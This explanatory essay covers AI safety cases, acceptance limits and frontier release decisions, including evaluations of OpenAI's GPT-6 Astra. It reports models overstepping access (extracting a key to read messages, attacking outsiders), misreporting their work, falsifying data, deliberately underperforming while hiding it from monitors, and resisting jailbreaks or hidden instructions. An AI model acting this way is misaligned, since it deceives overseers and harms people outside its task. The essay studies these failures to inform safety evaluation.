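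The same list would make updates safer. To save time, the framework rechecks only the parts that depend on what has changed and reuses stored results for the rest. This works if the developer has recorded every dependency. If two filters rely on the same outside service and the developer hasn't recorded this, an update to the service could weaken both while the framework keeps using their old passing scores.

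## Safety cases and acceptance criteria

After combining its results, a developer still has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough. Zhao's software restored the old chatbot when factual errors exceeded 4%, a limit that someone had to choose. The seventh premise is that the remaining risk is below a stated limit that the developer chose before seeing the results.

### Why the limit has to come first

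Suppose attackers get prohibited content from the children's maths tutor in 3% of attempts, and the developer then decides that anything under 4% is acceptable. If the result had been 5%, the developer might have set the limit at 6%. A safe tutor and an unsafe one would both pass, so passing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of safety.

Repeating a test can undermine even a fixed limit. If an unsafe tutor has a 10% chance of passing by luck, it has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. The developer must therefore fix the number of tests along with the limit, and report any failed tests. Kaur recommends that developers register the harms, the rates they want to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria in advance, as medical researchers do. Early drug approvals treated a lack of observed side effects in small trials as evidence of safety.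 Kaur traces modern trial rules to the failures that followed, including thalidomide.

A limit on the probability of harm also needs a time period. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability that AI systems cause a catastrophe while in use. If that is the monthly limit, the probability over a year can reach about 1.2%. They also want stricter limits for worse outcomes. Aviation does this with a grid of five severity levels and five likelihood levels, in which more severe outcomes must be less likely.

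Companies may instead state the limit in words. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires that, before release, a system that could amplify existing routes to severe harm have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Two reviewers could agree on every test result and still disagree on whether a system meets that standard.

### Weighing an unsafe release against a needless delay

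A developer can make two mistakes, which are to release an unsafe system or to delay an acceptable one. Kaur derives the limit from the cost of each. Let P be the probability, after testing, that the system is unsafe. The expected cost of releasing it is P times the cost of an unsafe release. The expected cost of waiting is (1 − P) times the cost of a needless delay. Releasing is justified if it costs no more than waiting:

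P × cost of unsafe release ≤ (1 − P) × cost of needless delay

Dividing both sides by (1 − P) and by the cost of delay gives

odds of "unsafe" × loss ratio ≤ 1

The odds are P / (1 − P), and the loss ratio is the loss from an unsafe release divided by the loss from a needless delay.

If a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, then before release the odds that the system is unsafe must be no higher than 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. If the odds start even, the tests must reduce them by a factor of 100. This takes 915 prompts without a harmful response for a harm rate of 1%, and far more for rarer harms.

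The four invented test results for the tutor divided the odds that it was unsafe by about 25. Multiplying the resulting odds by a loss ratio of 100 gives about 4, which is above 1, so the tutor should stay unreleased, even though it passed under a limit of a 5% probability of being unsafe. That limit corresponds to a loss ratio of 19, so whoever chose it was treating an unsafe release as only 19 times as bad as a needless delay, perhaps without realising it.

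People who accept the same evidence can still reach different verdicts. In this table, the tests have divided everyone's odds by 100:

| Probability of "unsafe" before testing | Loss ratio | Odds after testing × loss ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 1 | Release, but only just |
| 80% | 100 | 4 | Do not release |
| 50% | 1,000 | 10 | Do not release |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1.1 | Do not release, but only just |
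| 10% | 100 | 0.11 | Release |

Some of this disagreement is predictable, because the company loses sales during a delay while other people may suffer most of the harm from an unsafe release. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore choose a lower loss ratio than a regulator would. Kaur's reporting template includes both the loss ratio and the starting odds, which would at least let readers substitute their own values.

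The rule also identifies cases in which more testing cannot justify a release. In Kaur's example of an unsafe model with a 10% chance of recognising its tests, the odds could never fall below about 1 to 10, so with a loss ratio of 100, the odds multiplied by the loss ratio would stay at 10 or more. Release would then require either another kind of evidence or restricted access, so that a mistake would do less harm. The rule leaves out restricted access because it considers only release and delay.

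### Claims, arguments and evidence

The loss ratio determines how low the probability of "unsafe" must be, but the developer still has to justify its estimate of that probability. A safety case is one way to do this. Under the British defence standard quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the goal as showing that a system is "acceptably safe", which presupposes a limit on what is acceptable.

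The developer of the maths tutor might claim that no pupil with one account will get instructions for making a weapon. Its evidence might be that 30 expert attackers tried and failed. The argument is the set of reasons their failure supports the claim: the experts were at least as skilled as any pupil, the tutor they attacked is the one the school will use, and the judge would have noticed a success. Each reason is itself a claim that needs evidence, so a safety case grows into a tree of claims, which engineers often draw as a flow chart.

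Clymer and Gabrieli's team sort the main arguments into four types, which they explain by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond.

| Type of argument | The robber | The AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Is an infant | Could not cause the harm even without restrictions |
| Control | Is in jail | Could not cause it under the restrictions in place |
| Trustworthiness | Does not steal | Could cause it but reliably behaves as intended |
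| Deference | Is no threat, according to the head of security | Is safe, according to a credible AI adviser |

A test result supports only part of an inability argument. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model can't help a terrorist develop a biological weapon. Testers can't safely try the real task, so they ask exam questions on related science, and the model does badly. The developer must then show that a model that fails the exam would also fail to help in practice. In case the model was hiding its ability, the developer must also train it on good answers and show that this training would have exposed the ability. Finally, the developer must argue that nobody will make the model more capable during its deployment, for instance by connecting it to new software, and that the testers considered the routes a real attacker would take.

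Clymer and colleagues think such tests can provide strong evidence about weak models. They expect the argument to fail for models that can automate half of all cognitive work, because such models would probably have some dangerous abilities. Developers of such models would have to rely on control or trustworthiness instead.

In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases and warned that a full one could run to hundreds of pages. It thought that a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world was "probably infeasible" and that a case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe.

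### From red-team hours to yearly harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how red-team results could lead to such a bound. Its hypothetical AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards, so the developer can't argue that it is incapable of this. The developer instead claims that the assistant with safeguards adds less than a stated amount to the harm expected each year.

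The developer first asks experts to write the requests that a novice would need answered. Red team members then try to get the answers. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading safeguards. Partial answers count as fractions of a request, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unrestricted assistant's answer).

Account bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer measures the delay they cause separately. It lets red-teamers keep their accounts, but tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. To set the penalty, it has a second team measure how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

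These hours affect the risk because attackers eventually give up. The model assumes that a novice makes the same requests with or without safeguards, but takes longer:

time needed = time without safeguards + time spent evading them

A novice who gives up after three months therefore gets less far. The developer averages the probability of success over the different lengths of time that attackers are willing to spend, and then calculates

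expected yearly harm = attempts per year × average probability of success × damage per success

It does this once for a world with the safeguarded assistant and once for one without the assistant. The difference is the uplift, the harm the assistant adds beyond what attackers could do with their other resources.

The following figures are invented and based on the assumption that evading safeguards triples the time an attacker needs. A novice would therefore get as far in three months as they would have in one month without safeguards.

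| Time before giving up | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | With the unrestricted assistant | With the safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 40% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| Average | | 0.6% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

With 20 attempts a year and $1 billion of damage per success, the safeguarded assistant adds $60 million a year to expected harm, while the unrestricted one would add $500 million. A limit of $100 million would permit the safeguarded release. But with 40 attempts a year, the added harm would be $120 million, and the same red-team result would no longer be good enough for release.

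Only the evasion times come from the red team. Experts have to guess the number of attempts, the damage, how long attackers persist, and how often they would succeed without the assistant. They use tests of the unrestricted assistant's abilities to estimate how often attackers would succeed with it. The researchers call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They suggest cautious guesses but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

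The model can be useful even to someone who doesn't believe its totals. In the invented example, safeguards remove 88% of the uplift, whatever the number of attempts or the damage per success. A developer could use that figure to compare two sets of safeguards, but would still need guesses for those two quantities to show that the remaining risk is below a limit.

After release, the red team keeps searching for jailbreaks, including on the internet and black markets, and the developer promises to reduce any dangerous risk within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices still needed time to carry out an attack. They say the one-month period is arbitrary and would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause the harm within days.

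In the safety case, the researchers dismissed the danger that the assistant would behave well only during testing, partly because models in 2025 did not seem able to do this reliably. Newer models recognise many of their tests, so a developer would need new evidence to claim this inability today.

### Measuring what the model adds

Alarming-looking facts add little danger if anyone can find them in a library, but a dull-looking answer may add a lot if it solves the problem that usually defeats novices. Red teams tend to stop once a model produces harmful text (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*), so they don't learn whether anyone could use the text or could have managed without it.

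To find out, they propose experiments with at least three conditions. In one, people attempt a task with ordinary resources such as web search. In another, the AI system attempts it alone. In the third, people work with the AI system. The main measure is

uplift ratio = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with AI. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro's team would treat as a warning that the system has given people a new ability. The condition with AI alone shows whether people contributed anything or merely passed on the system's work.

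That warning could be a false alarm in a small trial. If none of 20 people succeeds without AI, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, by the same calculation that bounds a model's failure rate after a test with no failures. The ratio also doesn't show how large the danger is. An increase from 0.01% to 0.05% and one from 10% to 50% are both fivefold, but the second adds a thousand times as many successes. A safety case therefore needs the two success rates as well as their ratio.

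Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a safe substitute task. Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that performance on the substitute predicts performance on similar tasks. As an example of a minimum standard, they suggest that performance on the substitute should explain more than a quarter of the variation in people's results on those tasks. This would be better than choosing a substitute by intuition, but it could leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained. The real task may also differ from anything the researchers could check.

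They also object to studies that report "no significant difference" as though it meant no uplift. Suppose one of 20 people succeeds without AI and four of 20 succeed with it. The difference is not statistically significant, although success was four times as common. They recommend enough participants to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters for safety, such as a ratio of 5. If the study finds no significant effect, the researchers should run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any uplift larger than a preset limit.

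Vaccaro's team reviewed existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that they had too few participants, lacked control groups or used methods that made comparison difficult. Good studies can take months, and a developer may release several models in that time. The team suggest using past experiments to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and repeating the human trial when the predicted uplift crosses a limit. This would be cheaper, but it assumes that the relationship between benchmark scores and uplift stays the same from one model to the next.

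Better uplift trials could replace some of the guesses in the 2025 safety case with measurements, particularly the success rates with and without the assistant, but they could not measure how many people will attempt an attack or how long those people will keep trying.

### What the author of a safety case may miss

Safety case writers set out to show that a system is safe, which can lead them to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Clymer and colleagues report that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson criticized safety cases for often omitting important dangers, and warned that reviewers may not notice the gaps. They also cite Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, which raised a similar concern and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" to make reviewers concentrate on how a system might fail.

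Clymer's team proposes that independent experts write a risk case against the system alongside the developer's safety case, and that reviewers weigh the two as a court would. Regulators would fund the opposing experts so that they could put in at least as much work as the developer. This should expose many omissions, provided those experts get similar access to the system. It would help less if both sides had learned about the same threats from the same sources, since they could then miss the same problems, much as the students' programs failed on the same inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

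A safety case can also persuade readers without showing how confident they should be. Suppose it depends on ten claims, and experts are 95% sure of each. If their errors are independent, there is only a 60% chance that all ten claims are true. If the errors are not independent, the chance could be as low as 50%. Readers may not realise this when each claim looks well supported.

Authors can attach a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities, as the 2024 framework allows. To be 99.9% sure of all ten claims without assuming independence, experts would have to be 99.99% sure of each, on average. Few people can tell whether they are 99.99% sure of something or only 99% sure. The numbers are still useful for finding the claim that contributes the most doubt. If a claim is false, the case no longer shows that the risk is below the limit, but the system will not necessarily cause harm.

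### Claims that behaviour cannot settle

Tests that observe only what a model does may be unable to verify some claims in a safety case. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, compared 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents with the access that outside testers usually get. They concluded that many of the documents ask for assurance about hidden objectives, loss of control or catastrophic abilities, and that behavioural tests cannot provide it. They call this mismatch an "audit gap".

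A model that hides a dangerous objective throughout its tests leaves the same record as a model with no such objective. A reviewer therefore can't determine from the record which model the testers had, however many such tests they ran.

Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural testing for showing that a model has a particular ability, or for limiting bias and specified failures of robustness. To show the absence of deception or hidden objectives, they want evidence from inside the model, such as results from a probe, a small program that looks for a pattern in the model's activations. They cite one study in which probes caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If a probe with the 95% rate worked equally well on the model under review, the odds that an unflagged response was deceptive would fall to about one-twentieth of their original value.

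They propose a trial in which an independent verifier reruns three kinds of analysis on a protected computer:

- a probe for the property that the developer claims
- a test of whether disabling the relevant parts of the model changes its behaviour
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training.

An independent body, rather than the developer, would set the minimum scores for acceptance before the test, and the verifier would publish the result even if the model failed. Seth and Sankarapu think the simpler analyses could already run securely on models of up to about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but they do not consider the full set practical for the largest models.

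They think the strongest objection is that internal evidence could be just as misleading. A probe may find a pattern that has nothing to do with why the model behaves safely, or a developer might train a model to satisfy the probe. They hope that agreement between three methods would make such mistakes less likely. If the trial fails, they want governments to ask for narrower claims instead of accepting weaker evidence.

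Their survey has weaknesses too. They checked only four of the 21 documents against the original text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also had to judge how much access outside testers ought to have. These weaknesses affect the estimate of how widespread the gap is, but not the argument that two models that behave identically in testing can differ in use.

Control arguments raise the more important objection for a release decision. A developer may not need to prove that a model has no hidden objective if it can show that the model could not act on one. Seth and Sankarapu reply that whether a model has a hidden objective and whether it could act on one are different questions, and that laws often concern the model itself. That is a good reason to reconsider what the laws require. The seventh premise requires low risk from the whole system, so reliable controls could satisfy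 it even if nobody can establish what the model's objectives are. The controls would have to work even if the model tried to evade them, which is a demanding test for monitors that check as little as 0.2% of some traffic.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

Most safety cases concern release, but an AI agent can cause harm before then, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of training. According to The Indian Express, they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring but do not apply to internal or external deployment.

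OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. An aircraft manufacturer can learn from similar parts how a new part is likely to fail, but a more capable AI model may fail in a way its predecessors could not.

Some of the guidelines are more concrete. OpenAI recommends that developers repeatedly attack the isolated environments where agents train, keep records that agents cannot alter, and use a monitoring system that can pause a training run automatically. It also wants developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested and to set thresholds that block further progress. A developer could turn the last recommendation into an acceptance criterion by writing down the threshold and the method for measuring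 recognition before training starts.

By November, OpenAI had moved from aspiring to use safety cases to reporting that it had introduced them. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the company's processes and states that a model must pass a safety review before it advances from research to internal use, and again before external release.

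## How release decisions are made now

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a policy on when a model is safe enough to release. Both policies describe the required level of safety mostly in words and leave the company's own leaders to decide whether a model has reached it. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with limits on its hacking abilities and then withheld its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month.

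### OpenAI's limits on ability

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI development. A model reaches the "High" level when it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" level when it could open new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at both levels, and at the Critical level it also requires them during development.

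Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group made up of the company's own safety leaders reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can approve or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The framework leads to numerical limits on ability. In biology, OpenAI compares a model's test scores with "indicative thresholds", which for three of the four High tests are the scores of an expert who does better than about 80% of other experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, gives these results:

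| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra refused many of these questions. OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers in case the model could have answered correctly, and Astra therefore exceeded three thresholds. OpenAI treated it as High for that reason. If OpenAI had counted refusals as wrong answers, Astra would have exceeded only two thresholds.

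Astra stayed below the limit on all four tests for the Critical level in biology. Three of those tests were new, and OpenAI set their limits partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It called the limits preliminary and difficult to set. A reader can't tell from the card whether OpenAI set them before it saw Astra's scores.

OpenAI also retired an older test, in which a model had to find the one protein in a group of five that binds to its target. The model wasn't supposed to know that there was only one. By reading transcripts, OpenAI discovered that some early versions had worked it out from a variable name containing "single_true".

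OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but sets no comparable number for them, such as a maximum attack success rate or a maximum probability of harm. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to check first that any such change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to announce it. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

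### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied required protections to levels of model ability. Version 3.0, from February 2026, instead asks for a "strong argument" that the company has guarded against each risk, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic accepts that people will disagree about what counts as strong.

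Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve it if the decision to proceed depends heavily on "marginal risk". Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in certain circumstances.

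One of its thresholds is numerical, covering a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. But the number describes the model's capability, and the response to reaching the threshold is again a strong argument.

The standard also depends on Anthropic's competitors. The company commits to making the strong argument when it leads the field, and to at least matching competitors that have strong safety measures. Thezvi points out that this does not cover a likely case, where a close competitor has weaker measures.

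This makes the decision to release Claude Opus 5.5 harder to assess. Thezvi thought the model gave Anthropic a clear edge, which would mean the stricter standard applied. Someone who thought OpenAI was close behind could conclude that it did not. Even an outsider with every test result would therefore have to judge how far ahead Anthropic was to know which standard applied. The policy also commits Anthropic to explaining how each new model changes the latest Risk Report. The previous month's report had raised the risk from misaligned models to "low", a label that readers can't check against a measured rate.

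### Why OpenAI classed Astra as Critical

A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test that uses known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of those flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI then built a test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

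OpenAI's experts next asked Astra to break into real software in a laboratory, without giving it any ideas. It broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official version. It took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

The security company Irregular reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest real-world challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but never succeeded against a fully hardened target. Whether OpenAI's browser and operating system count as "many" hardened systems is a matter of judgement. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, which required it to protect the model more strictly.

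### The evidence on Astra's safeguards

Two days before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the company believed the safeguards were sufficient. It also stated that a new round of red teaming was under way, but did not specify what result would change the company's mind. At first only a small group of testers would be able to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI also made the model refuse more requests from accounts it considered risky.

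The table gives the share of cases in which each model failed. OpenAI ran most of these tests on the model without the filters and monitoring in the finished product.

| Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Did not refuse a cyber jailbreak request | 41% | 8.5% |
| Obeyed hidden instructions at least once in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Tried to get round a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
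| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a decoy outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office work | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra did better on every line. OpenAI built the tests of blocked commands and access restrictions after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained the model on them. The size of some improvements is less certain. OpenAI notes that it designed its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, which makes those models look worse in comparison.

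The result for hidden instructions comes from Gray Swan, which used 1,810 attacks selected from its contests. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted such instructions 99.79% of the time. If each query were an independent attempt, the 0.21% failure rate would give an attacker about a 3% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. Gray Swan's figure is almost three times as high, probably because its attacks had already worked on other models. A buyer who saw only OpenAI's 99.79% would underestimate what a practised attacker can do.

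OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. A monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times, or about once in 1,600 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. In one case Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking. The replay was fairly realistic. When another AI model had to pick between the real and simulated versions of a task, it picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would have meant that it couldn't tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the replays, while such remarks appeared in 0.76% of the original sessions.

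OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists Astra's reduced "monitorability", meaning how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour, among the main facts about the launch. In one experiment, OpenAI told models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming.

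This affects the biology results too, because a model that hid its ability would stay below the thresholds. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, so the experiment does not show that it would do so without being told to. In another test, monitors that could also see the model's actions caught almost all sabotage attempts. OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new evidence of good behaviour, but it does not give the limit.

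### What outside testers found

AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where someone appeared to have left internet access on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra took malicious actions against outsiders, such as trying to get harmful code into another group's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in only two of 500 runs, though that result is still compatible with a true rate of 1.3%.

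AISI's 12% is hard to reconcile with the zero in OpenAI's decoy test, since both tests gave Astra a hard challenge and a tempting target outside it. Differences between the scenarios may explain the gap. Astra also often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and AISI did not yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour. A developer that ran only one of these tests could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether Astra keeps to its task.

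Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra. The model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it was allowed to think. Because Astra so often suspected it was being tested, and because the testing time was so short, Apollo decided that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

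The card also contains a rare check on reproducibility. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran the same virology questions as OpenAI and reported a score of 57.8%, leaving out the questions Astra refused. OpenAI reported two scores, one counting refusals as wrong and the other counting them as right. The gap between these scores implies that Astra refused about 7% of the questions, so OpenAI's result would be about 60% if it also left out refusals. That is little more than two percentage points from SecureBio's score, which is reassuring for a test of knowledge. Jailbreak tests depend much more on the attacker's skill and have no equivalent check.

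AISI did not have time to finish testing how well monitors could catch Astra when it used tools. It did find that summaries of the model's reasoning were missing from up to 80% of some long sessions, which would have left little to read for outside monitors that relied on them.

### Whether an outsider would have released it

This evidence suggests that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most tests, but it doesn't settle whether releasing Astra was safe, because Astra is also a much more capable attacker. The share of cyber jailbreak requests that the model failed to refuse fell by a factor of 4.8 from Sol to Astra. If a successful jailbreak of Astra does more than 4.8 times as much damage as one of Sol, and attackers try equally often, the expected harm before other safeguards is higher with Astra.

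Outsiders know least about those other safeguards. OpenAI's leaders based their decision on an internal Safeguards Report, and the company published a summary that leaves out details attackers could use. That is a good reason for secrecy, but readers have to trust OpenAI about the part of the system that blocks the remaining 8.5%.

A reviewer could reasonably have chosen either a restricted release or a longer delay based on the published evidence. A reviewer who considered an unsafe release 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay would want much stronger evidence than Apollo's three days could provide, but one who considered it only 20 times as bad might be satisfied.

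### Why OpenAI withheld the next model

Less than a month after Astra's release, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview that thezvi quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become worse in two ways: it was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

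Jain said which way both changes went but gave no rates, so an outsider can't tell how much worse the model was or whether a fixed limit would have blocked its release. OpenAI's explanations also differ in emphasis. Sam Altman, its chief executive, presented the decision as a normal business decision, because the model would not have been good for users. In November the company described it as holding back a model that needed more time to meet safety standards.

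OpenAI seems to have compared each model with the one before it. That is a useful test, and the company could easily write it down as a rule in advance. But OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its honesty had declined, after releasing GPT-6 Astra despite a decline in its monitorability, or how well monitors could catch its dishonesty. There may be good reasons for treating the two declines differently, since GPT-6 Astra had improved in so many other ways, but nobody outside the company could have predicted either decision from the framework.

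### Reviews before each stage

OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage of the safety reviews it described in November 2026. It trusts the model least during research, so it trains the model without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. Once employees can connect the model to real code and internal systems, OpenAI depends more on the model's behaviour and on monitoring.

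These reviews can catch a problem before it reaches customers, which a single test before release can't do. They also give the company practice in halting work. After a faulty setting gave a model in training limited internet access on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

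That control has a number an engineer could test, but the review itself does not. OpenAI says it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access, and that its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. A developer can advance its own model to the next stage without the regulator's approval that an aircraft manufacturer needs.

### How twelve developers' policies score

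Like OpenAI and Anthropic, other AI companies have vague safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. It supported each grade with quotations from the policy and an explanation. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%.

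The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could therefore improve their governance quickly by copying one another. Copying would help them much less with analysing risk, where even the best commitments fall short. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, partly because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

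Stelling and colleagues want developers to pair each limit on a model's ability with a minimum standard for its safeguards. For the children's maths tutor, a developer might write that if the model can answer half of a set of questions about making weapons, its safeguards must stop at least 99.9% of attempts to get those answers. The developer would also have to show that stopping 99.9% keeps the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI's biology thresholds cover the first part of such a rule, the limit on ability.

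The team graded what companies had promised in writing, so a careless company with a detailed policy could outscore a careful one with a short policy. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal whose lead author also worked on the grading, and another group might weight the criteria differently. Anthropic's 34% predates version 3.0 of its policy. That version removed fixed safety levels, which would probably lower the company's score on specific commitments, although the Risk Reports might raise its score on transparency.

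### What the law requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial tests. A developer can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, under which it must give its safety framework to the EU's AI Office. The Act does not set a score that a model must reach.

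California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they break their own rules. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The law may discourage precise promises, because a company that commits to stopping 99.9% of attacks is easier to fine than one that commits to stopping them "as appropriate".

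A company may also define catastrophic risk one way for the law and another way for its own decisions. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI's practices meet the European and Californian rules, notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

Outside testers are getting better access. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the work, the testers can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to OpenAI's researchers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests. The agreements should address Apollo's complaint about having too little time. They let the testers find and report problems, but the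 terms OpenAI has described don't include the power to block a release.

thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. OpenAI has written that standards could provide shared definitions of good evidence and minimum requirements for safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. A common method for measuring attack success rates would be a valuable start. The companies would still be judging their own products, so the body would need outside members before its limits had as much authority as a regulator's.

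### The case for deciding by judgement

A developer could reasonably answer that it is too early for fixed limits. A poor limit can be worse than none if it stops people from looking at other evidence. If OpenAI had promised to release Astra if it resisted 99% of hidden instructions, the model would have passed on OpenAI's own test, and reviewers would have had no formal reason to consider AISI's 12% figure or the decline in monitorability.

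Judgement also led OpenAI to some cautious decisions. It classed Astra as Critical although Irregular had not seen the model succeed against fully hardened targets, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for the model to cross a published threshold. Stelling's team accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, and that discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain. It is also not obvious who should decide instead. Thezvi objects to Anthropic judging its own arguments, but concedes that a government with a veto over releases could abuse it.

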